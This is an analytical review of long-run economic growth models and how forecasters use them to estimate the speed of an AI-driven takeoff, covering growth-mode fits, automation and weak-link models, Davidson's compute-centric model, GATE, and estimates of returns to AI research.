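The results are similar elsewhere. In data for 23 countries since 1950, the additive model has the smaller error in 22, and in the median country its error is 44% smaller. (The exception is Greece in the paper's table but Ireland in its text.) TFP in South Korea and Taiwan also rose in nearly straight lines during their years of very fast growth. The evidence for China is ambiguous, because growth there changed abruptly around 1980.

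This is strong evidence against constant percentage growth in TFP since the Second World War. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, since Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a gently rising curve. They also didn't test a hyperbola or growth modes. A hyperbola bends upwards even more than an exponential, so the same decades should count against it too, but those decades are a tiny part of the record that Roodman and Hanson try to explain.

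### Priors and fit

None of Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman has run an equally careful test on the whole record, so much of their disagreement is about which description they should consider more likely before looking at the data.

Christiano favors continuous acceleration over a model with three exponentials. The exponential model has more parameters, and belief in it has to be spread over all their possible values, so each particular version starts out less probable. He suspects that people take it seriously only because they have heard of agricultural and industrial "revolutions". If that folklore is as unreliable as the ancient population figures, it can't support the model. He also expected Roodman's equation to fit Chinese population history better than a series of exponentials would, even though it has fewer parameters, but he didn't present a calculation. When he tried fitting various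 random growth models, a single continuous process often produced histories that looked like two curves joined together.

Garfinkel gives simplicity less weight. He would be surprised if one variable, a few constants and some noise could describe ten thousand years of economic history. He also argues that whenever something has recently started growing faster, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably. In his view, extending that curve usually gives bad predictions, because the faster growth usually comes from a one-off change.

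Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but accepted that growth may come in episodes, because his own model could not explain the industrial revolution as random noise. However, he knew of no simple equations that determine the economy's future from its present state and produce such episodes.

He also thought Garfinkel had focused too much on whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed. Garfinkel's range for B up to 1700 is clearly below 1, but its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

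Another disagreement is about how to count time. Christiano expects growth to speed up after some number of doublings, so he gives more weight to recent centuries, which contain more of them. Garfinkel's regressions treat the record more evenly. The years since 1500 make up about 4% of the time since 10,000 BCE but contain almost 40% of world population doublings.

These writers differ less in their conclusions than in their arguments. Christiano thinks the long-run record shows only that a new acceleration is a "maybe, maybe not", and he looks to current technology for the answer. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

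### How long does a growth mode last?

Some forecasters have used growth modes to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might bring the next transition. In Hanson's figures, for example, the hunting mode lasted 8.9 doublings of output and the farming mode 7.6. The industrial mode had gone through at least 9.2 doublings by 2000 and has added about 1.2 since, so two modes have ended in about 27 doublings.

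Suppose every doubling has the same unknown chance of ending a mode. A forecaster who starts with no opinion about this chance should then put the probability that the present mode survives n more doublings at about (27/(27 + n))². This gives a 13% chance of a transition within the next two doublings, which take about 40 years at today's growth rate. The median wait is 11 doublings, or more than two centuries.

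To raise the probability that a transition is near from 13% to 50%, other evidence has to be between six and seven times more likely if a transition is near than if it isn't. Sceptics of near-term AGI have argued that the evidence from AI trends falls well short of that. Others argue that two past cases are a very weak starting point, which good evidence about AI can easily outweigh. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about AI, and much less about the history.

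The calculation also depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. If every year has the same chance of ending a growth mode, two endings in two million years give a probability of about 0.004% for another ending in the next 40 years. Counting doublings makes more sense if a larger economy has more chances to discover a new way of growing, as Hanson suggests, but two transitions are too few to confirm this.

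### Has output ever jumped this way before?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies Christiano's test to the past. For each date in a GWP series based mostly on DeLong's, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double. If that was n years, they checked whether output had ever doubled in 4n years or less before that doubling began. If it hadn't, they counted the case as a sharp takeoff, though a much slower one than people fear from AI.

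They found two apparent cases:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000.
- It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years.

The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, because growth had already been rising for long enough. This agrees with Hanson's fit, in which the farming transition is the abrupt one. The period from 1300 to 1600 came close, because output doubled in those three centuries but had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

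The data for both cases are very poor. The population figures behind them come from the one speculative paragraph that Garfinkel traced. Kremer's series has 7 million people in 4000 BCE. If there were 3.5 million or fewer in 8000 BCE, which the wide range of early estimates allows, population had already doubled over those 4,000 years and the first case probably disappears. For the second case, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from growth of $0.6 billion over 15,000 years. AI Impacts also warns on the page that its spreadsheet is "temporarily wrong".

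A sharp takeoff in output would therefore be unprecedented in the period with good data, and perhaps in all of history. But the good data cover only one transition between growth regimes, so the lack of a precedent is weak evidence about the next transition.

### The descriptions side by side

The parameter counts below leave out the size of random errors, except for the single accelerating curve, where shocks are part of the equation.

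| Description | Parameters | Best evidence | Worst misfit | Implication for takeoff in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerating curve with shocks | 4 | Growth rose over the very long run and again after 1500 | Growth has not accelerated since the 1960s | Gradual |
| Three growth modes (CES) | 8 | Close fit to two million years of estimates | Predicted too little growth for 1900–2000 and too much since | Sharp, if the next mode is about 100 times faster |
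| One step around the Industrial Revolution | About 5: a starting level, two growth rates, a date and a duration | Little clear acceleration before 1500, and very different economies before and after | Several waves of faster growth before 1500, if the radiocarbon evidence is right | None without a further step of unknown size and speed |
| Overlapping S-curves | 3 per curve | Some technologies improve quickly and then level off | Decades of steady improvement in chips, batteries and farming | Any speed, followed by a slowdown |
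| Additive TFP with breaks | 6 for three periods | Better ten-year forecasts in 22 of 23 countries | Did not foresee the faster progress of the 1930s | No takeoff through TFP without a much larger break than in the 1930s |

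## Modelling machines that replace workers

Growth models with automation include how AI would change who or what does the work, which curves fitted to past data leave out. The forecaster assumes which tasks machines can do and calculates how fast output then grows.

### Capital without more workers

These models start from a production function, an equation that gives output from inputs:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

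K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third today. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26.

Suppose that output is 100 and capital is 250, that people invest 20% of output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its simulations of the American economy from the same ratios. Investment adds 20 and wear removes 12.5, so capital grows by 3% and output by 1%. But wear grows as fast as capital, while investment grows only as fast as output. Growth stops when capital reaches 506 and output reaches 126.5, because investment and wear are then both 25.3.

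Automation changes the exponent α, which can represent the share of tasks that machines do if we treat production as a long list of tasks. The table keeps the same saving and depreciation rates and holds technology and the workforce fixed. In each row, a dollar of capital initially yields 40 cents of output a year.

| Share of tasks machines do | Output growth at the start | Time until growth halves | Total rise in output before growth stops |
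|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1% | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| Two thirds | 2% | 29 years | 2.6 times |
| 90% | 2.7% | 97 years | 69 times |
| 100% | 3% | Never | No limit |

In the last row, output no longer depends on labour and equals AK. Capital then grows at sA − d, where s is the saving rate and d is depreciation. With s = 0.2, A = 0.4 and d = 0.05, that is 3%. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, so growth doesn't slow as capital accumulates.

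Full automation removes the limit that labour puts on growth, but with these values the economy grows no faster than the world economy does now. The growth rate depends on A, which *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) interprets as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. At the same saving and depreciation rates, 30% growth requires A to be 1.75 instead of 0.4. If A rises by 2% a year, growth reaches 11% after 35 years and 27% after 70.

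### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how productive capital could become if some of it consisted of AI workers. They assume that technology never improves and that investors divide their money between AI workers and ordinary machinery. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is about $15,000.

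Their estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000, right on the threshold. They assumed that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and priced that much computing at 2023 rates. If we ignore depreciation, as they do, their condition implies growth of 0.3 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7, where c is the cost of an AI worker.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year at 20% saving |
|---|---|
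| $15,000 (their best guess) | 30% |
| $115,000 (the same, plus a $100,000 industrial robot) | 7% |
| $150,000 (if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing) | 6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu mention both higher costs as uncertainties. They also expect costs to fall, since hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. A tenfold fall in cost multiplies growth by five.

Firms would buy machines that replace workers even if the machines were very expensive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start buying all-purpose robots once capital per worker exceeds α/(1−α) times the price of a robot. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 per worker. If α is a third, a machine that could do everything one worker does would be worth buying at any price under about $850,000. Rising wages keep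 raising this limit, so if such machines can be built, they eventually become profitable even if their price never falls.

Machines also need land, minerals and energy, which investment cannot simply multiply. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. If that share stays fixed at 5%, full automation no longer makes growth accelerate without limit, but long-run growth becomes 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times today. If technology improves by 1% a year, output then grows by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. If resources are harder to replace than a fixed share implies, their share of income rises as machines multiply, and the supply of resources eventually limits output.

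### Ninety per cent of tasks become almost free

The task table assumed an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that machines can't do limit how much automating the other tasks raises output. Jones calls these limiting tasks weak links.

Economists call a related pattern the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When some goods become cheap to make, spending and workers move towards goods and services whose production has not improved, and the prices of these rise. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example that baristas in Washington earn over $17 an hour before tips, while the average wage in India is $2 to $3. Pouring coffee takes little skill and machines can already do it, but wages in a rich city reflect what people there can earn and spend in the rest of the local economy.

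Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Let f be the share of tasks that remain (here 0.1) and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If workers and other inputs move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), which is Erdil and Besiroglu's formula rewritten in terms of σ. If they stay where they are, the factor is only (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), which is Jones and Tonetti's formula.

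| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs move to the remaining tasks | 100 times (26% a year over 20 years) | 27 times (18% a year) |
| Inputs stay where they are | 10 times (12% a year) | 2.7 times (5% a year) |

Moving the inputs to the remaining tasks always multiplies the result by ten, because each of those tasks gets ten times as much work. Retraining can therefore matter more than the elasticity. If lorry drivers can become nurses within a few years, the top row is more accurate.

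All four figures are upper limits because they are based on infinite AI output on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the present input to each task, output can rise no more than tenfold, even if every task is automated. They estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered an elasticity below about a third implausible, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Both cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a range of 0.45 to 0.87, whereas Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey with a mean of 0.3 and newer studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti add that such studies overstate the elasticity between tasks, because part of the substitution they measure is firms automating new tasks.

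They also point out that the share of American business income that pays for computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce this decline, because the price of an input then falls faster than its use rises. The decline supports the direction of their claim, but it isn't enough to determine whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.6.

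### Weak links in the American record

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, firms hand a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. By their estimate, if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) since then would have been lost, even if machines had improved as fast as they actually did.

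Modelling automation required data on which tasks firms had automated and when. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and firms automate about 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

The results depend heavily on these judgements. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warned in their January 2026 draft that ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results.

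The 81% includes work that machines took over long ago, such as threshing grain. Davidson's percentages count only work that people were paid for in 2020, so the two measures aren't comparable.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation speeds up research as well as production. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the 2040 growth figure to 13%.

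The second case isn't a forecast from where the economy stands. It starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the actual trend.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from automation to more automation, Φ. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3% is initial growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes even if a shrinking set of tasks always needs people. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4%.

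Φ can also be used to estimate takeoff speed. Jones and Tonetti use a simple hyperbola as a rough guide to how soon the explosion comes. The hyperbola's exponent, the B from the section on accelerating curves, is Φ − 1, so takeoff is gradual on Christiano's output test as long as Φ is 3 or less. For Φ to exceed 3, firms would have to automate about 6% of the remaining tasks every year. The fastest rate Jones and Tonetti found in any sector was 4.2%, in computers.

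### Results that have changed

The most quoted figure from this work, output only 4% higher by 2040, is already out of date. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* used it in March 2026 to illustrate how little growth economists expect. It comes from the January draft, which also put the gain at 19% by 2060. That month's calculations used an elasticity of 0.5, and growth exploded roughly 178 years after the start. The March version used 0.3. With that value, Φ for the historical case is 0.95, and growth slowly approaches 19% a year instead of exploding. By July the newest version used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

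The change from 0.5 to 0.3 turned an explosion into steady growth, but it lowered the gain by 2060 only from 19% to 13%. Jones and Tonetti get a similar result within the March version, where they simulate one future in which machines never learn the last 3% of tasks, one in which they learn all of them, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the historical case, the three growth paths look the same for 75 years, so growth data from those years could not be used to tell which future was coming.

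The economics blogger behind Bayesian Investor objects to the pace of automation in these simulations. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines do the weak-link tasks. Jones expects people to keep some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI to overtake people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

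In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, so the dispute is about when that will happen. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks each year, the share left to people falls from 19% in 2023 to 5% around 2090. For that share to reach 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year. The historical estimates are all far lower, but they describe machines built for particular jobs, and Bayesian Investor argues that AI is no longer like that. He accepts that other weak links, such as energy, will limit growth after 2030.

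### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from history, while Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, derives it from the resources used to train AI. His model estimates capability takeoff, measured as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

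His central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the software:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If new software gets the same result from half as much computation, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do 100% of tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20%, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

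He reaches his estimate in stages:

1. If people increase spending and improve chips and software without any help from AI, effective compute grows by about half a power of ten a year. Four powers of ten then take eight years.
2. A more detailed simulation with extra bottlenecks, still without help from AI, takes about 12 years.
3. When AI also does part of the work in chip research, software research and the wider economy, the time falls to about five years.
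4. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median was about three years, with 10% of runs under 0.8 years and 10% over 12.5.

The last step shortens takeoff partly because some assumptions are incompatible. If human-level AI needs only 1,000 times today's effective compute, the gap can't be a factor of 10,000. So if AI is easy to build, takeoff also tends to be fast.

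*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* summarises the mathematics behind these results. The model has three production functions, for goods, chip research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and computing, with an elasticity that limits how much AI can raise output while there are tasks it cannot do. The paper's own run of the model gives a median of 3.6 years.

The model leaves out training data and the delay between developing an AI system and using it. It also assumes that 2020 methods would have produced human-level AI given enough computation. Davidson adjusted for some of these limitations by judgement, which widened his range but left the median at three years. The size of the effective-compute gap affects the result more than almost any economic input, and Davidson describes the evidence for it as weak.

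### GATE and the case that bottlenecks matter less

Epoch AI, a research group that had helped Davidson program his model, released its own model, *GATE*, in 2025. In *GATE*, investors choose how much to spend on computing, and research on chips and software increases the effective compute each dollar buys. The amount of effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Building computing centres and factories too quickly costs extra.

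Working on GATE changed Potlogea and Ho's minds about Baumol effects, they write in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They had expected that AI would need to automate a very high share of tasks before growth jumped. In the model's default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at 50 to 70%. Stronger bottlenecks between tasks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration.

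They then added three assumptions that might slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot change tasks. Growth in the model was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

The formula for almost free tasks helps to explain these results. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, making 30% of tasks free raises output about 2.5-fold once workers have moved to the remaining tasks. This adds 20% a year to growth if it happens over five years, and 3% if it takes thirty. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the five-year figure is still 11%. Growth in GATE is fast mainly because automation is fast, which results from the enormous sums that investors in the model spend.

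GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual investors spent far less, and a $500 billion project counted as huge. Adding the first two obstacles lowered the optimum only to about 15% of world output. The default run also has growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. World growth is about 3% in 2026, so the economy has not followed that path. Their narrower finding that output can accelerate long before AI does everything still stands. Their claim that Baumol effects are overrated holds only if automation proceeds far faster than it has.

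Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology. GATE also leaves out TFP growth, which would make output rise faster. Potlogea and Ho find near-certainty on either side hard to justify.

### Increasing returns and the knife-edge objection

The AK model produces a constant growth rate, but in the most extreme forecasts growth keeps accelerating. The models behind these forecasts produce that acceleration by assuming that some output is invested in better technology as well as in more machines.

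Davidson's 2021 report bases its argument on models that economists had built to explain steady growth. When he changed one assumption, letting capital substitute very well for labour, most of the models predicted explosive growth, because investment could then produce more labour. He also considers stagnation quite possible if AI falls short of this, because a slowly growing population supplies fewer new researchers.

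According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth accelerates if r + α is greater than one, where r is the returns to research and α is the exponent on all the inputs that investment can increase. They use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the American economy. α is currently a third, so the sum is about 0.65 and growth does not accelerate. If AI workers raise α above 0.68, it will.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* objects that such results are "a trivial consequence" of knife-edge assumptions. In an AK model, α is exactly one. If it is slightly lower, returns diminish and growth eventually stops. If it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. The paper also questions whether r would stay at 0.32 if the number of AI researchers multiplied, and predicts that it would fall towards zero without a major breakthrough.

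Part of the answer is that the condition r + α > 1 holds over a wide range of values. But that relies on r, so a better test is to set r to zero and calculate how quickly growth fades when α is below one. Suppose that AI workers make capital yield $1.50 a year per dollar, as Erdil and Besiroglu's best guess implies, with 20% saving and 5% depreciation.

| α | Growth at the start | Time until growth halves | Rise in output by then |
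|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | Never | – |
| 0.95 | 24% | 62 years | 28,000 times |
| 0.8 | 20% | 15 years | 9 times |

Whether output goes to infinity depends on a precise threshold, but output could grow very fast for a decade or two even just below it. At 0.95, physical limits would matter long before diminishing returns did.

Davidson had used the knife-edge argument against models that explain steady exponential growth from within, since they usually need a finely balanced assumption too. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's report, doubted that this matters much. His *Comments on GWP Growth* points out that any theory that predicts something restricts the possibilities, and Newton's physics does so very sharply. He asks whether the restrictions are plausible and fit the evidence.

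The essay also objects that increasing returns in one firm need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets better as it grows eventually meets customers who would rather have a hamburger, and ideas about pizza may not help it make hamburgers. This objection raises serious doubt about r, which economists have rarely measured for whole economies.

The other objection is that people must eventually buy what machines make, or profits collapse. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines can build more machines unaided, but making consumer goods still takes human labour, with an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital, where α is capital's share in producing consumer goods. If capital grows by 25% a year and α is a third, consumption grows by about 8% a year, which is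 far short of explosive but four times the long-run trend in rich countries.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they take this objection more seriously than most. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported, but smugglers took both abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth this century, which allows a considerable chance that regulation or shortages of things like energy will prevent it.

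### Measuring what governs the speed

| Parameter | Effect on speed | Where to look | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rate | Sets how much capital the economy adds each year | National accounts | Interest rates and the distribution of income would both change |
| Cost of an AI worker | A tenfold fall multiplies growth by five under full automation | Prices of chips, robots and AI services | Current prices are for systems that replace parts of a job |
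| Rate of automation of remaining tasks | Doubling it roughly doubles Φ | Surveys of firms, records of what workers do | No official series exists |
| Elasticity between tasks | From 0.3 to 0.5, the gain in the 90% case goes from 27 to 100 times | Changes in what each input earns as it becomes cheaper | Most studies measure capital against labour |
| Income share of land and resources | Limits long-run growth under full automation | National accounts | A low share now may rise when resources become scarce |
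| Effective compute between 20% and 100% of tasks | Sets the distance in Davidson's model | Tests of AI systems as training grows | Economic data contain almost no information about it |

Of these, the rate of automation is the most useful to measure better. It explains the difference between Jones and Tonetti's two futures and most of their disagreement with Bayesian Investor. Surveys could improve on ChatGPT's judgement of it fairly cheaply.

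A steady labour share of income is weak evidence that automation is not accelerating growth. The share falls to zero under full automation, but in Jones and Tonetti's baseline, capital's share stays near 37% while growth accelerates. Automation gives capital more tasks, but better machines make each of those tasks cheaper, and the two effects cancel out.

Korinek thought the most useful lesson forecasters could take from growth models was to watch for increasing returns to the inputs that investment can increase. When he reviewed Davidson's report, he saw no clear sign in the data that technology had slowly become a better substitute for labour.

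## Modelling machines that do research

The models in the previous section treat AI mainly as labour that makes goods. If AI also does research, including research on AI, each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next. Economists model this feedback by replacing people with machines in the standard equation for research.

### The law of ideas

In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces ideas and ideas get harder to find. With A for the level of technology and R for research effort, the usual equation is

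dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, the pace rises by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles, unless research effort rises to make up for it.

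Growth stays steady when these effects cancel, which happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r, so each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of technology. Erdil and Besiroglu put r at 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, sustaining total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1.3% a year takes about 4% more research effort every year, and growth slowly declines if research effort stops rising.

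### Replacing the researchers

Suppose AI takes over all research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. A now stands for software quality, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do. Software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort R is proportional to A. Putting this into the growth equation gives

g = c × A^(λ−β)

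where c is another constant. When software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is above one. If r is exactly one, growth stays constant, and if r is below one, growth fades even though AI does all the work.

This kind of acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that software progress could plausibly keep getting faster with hardware held constant. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, because developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.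 They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

The condition is stricter if AI does only part of the research. Suppose it does a fraction f of the tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies research effort by 2^f, and progress accelerates only if f × r is above one. If r is 1.25, AI would have to do more than 80% of the tasks.

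### The letter r

Papers on this subject use r for different quantities, and the thresholds differ too.

- For Chan and colleagues, r is λ/β for AI software, and the threshold is one.
- Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32 is the same ratio for the whole economy. Their threshold, from the previous section, is r + α > 1, so r itself can be far below one.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has two ratios, r_E and r_C, and both must exceed one.
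- In most other economic writing, r is the interest rate.

Some studies set λ to one and report only β. In that case r is 1/β, so a β of 3.1 is the same estimate as an r of 0.32.

### Several kinds of research at once

AI workers need both software and chips, which cost money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Automating research starts two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips increase the supply of AI researchers, who improve both further. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

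Their calibration puts β at about 3.1 for the whole economy, 0.2 for chips and 1 for software. With λ at one, doubling research effort produces about a third of a doubling in general technology, one doubling in software quality and five doublings in chip performance. With these values, growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of tasks throughout the economy, 17% of tasks in software and hardware research, or 20% of tasks in hardware research alone.

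A short calculation reproduces these thresholds. It assumes that AI does a fraction f of the tasks in research and production, that the elasticity between tasks is one, and that the human workforce stays the same size. The effective number of AI workers is software quality × chip performance × the quantity of chips people have bought. The calculation raises that number by 1% and adds up the further growth in AI workers that each part of the economy eventually generates.

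| Route | Reasoning | Growth sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Effort rises by f%, and β is 1 | f |
| Chip research | Effort rises by f%, and β is 0.2 | 5f |
| Production | More AI workers make more goods, and part of the extra output buys chips | f |
| General technology | Effort rises by f%, β is 3.1, and higher productivity pays for more chips | f/(3.1 × s) |

In the last row, s is labour's share of income. If AI does f% of the production tasks that labour used to do, output at first rises by s × f%. People invest part of the gain, and capital grows until it has caught up with output, which multiplies the original rise by 1/s. The s therefore cancels for production, leaving a rise of f%, but it does not cancel for general technology.

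With a labour share of 0.6, the last term is 0.54f and the total is 7.54f. With a share of 0.65, they are 0.50f and 7.50f. The loop sustains itself once the total exceeds one, which happens at f = 13.3% in both cases. If AI works only on software and chips, the total is 6f and the threshold is 16.7%. If it works only on chips, the total is 5f and the threshold is 20%.

Chip research supplies two-thirds of the total, so the low thresholds depend mostly on the β of 0.2. If ideas for better chips became harder to find and β rose to 0.5, AI would need to do 22% of tasks everywhere, or 50% of hardware research alone. The condition also ignores delay, counting a better chip design as much as a better algorithm even though the chip reaches researchers years later.

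If AI does all software research and nothing else is automated, the total is exactly one, so progress would continue at a constant rate. A little automation in other sectors raises the total above one. In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to recent AI trends, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The calculation above gives a total of 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.03, or 1.33, for that case.

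Crossing one of these thresholds would not cause a sudden jump in growth, because growth accelerates very slowly just above it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. That is twice the 13% threshold, but it concerns one AI developer and not chip design or the rest of the economy. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of one. With a lower elasticity, the 87% of tasks left to people would eventually limit growth. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation keeps advancing fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek from the network paper, acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

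### Estimating r from past research

The basic way to estimate r is to divide doublings of output by doublings of input. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

Computer chess has unusually good data on output, because ratings show how strong the best programs were at each date. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess, and Tadepalli gives their result as 0.83, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.12.

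Data for modern AI are worse. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 post for Epoch AI, measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers. For output they had only an average rate of software progress in each field. Their central estimate is 1.26 for computer vision, with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Chan and colleagues base their argument largely on these estimates. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the central values in Chan and colleagues' supplement are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives an r of 1.39.

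Papers are a crude measure of effort, so Ho and Whitfill also collected data on OpenAI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Language models needed about a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about 67% of research spending and use that share as its weight. If staff get the remaining weight, then

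r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

They put the share of spending on computing between 59% and 75%, and r stays just below one throughout that range.

| Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language model papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| OpenAI staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.93–0.99, from the share of computing alone |

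Nearly all of these ranges are too wide or too close to one to settle the matter, and the field with the best measure of output has the lowest estimate. (The narrow range for OpenAI reflects uncertainty about one input and treats the growth rates as exact.)

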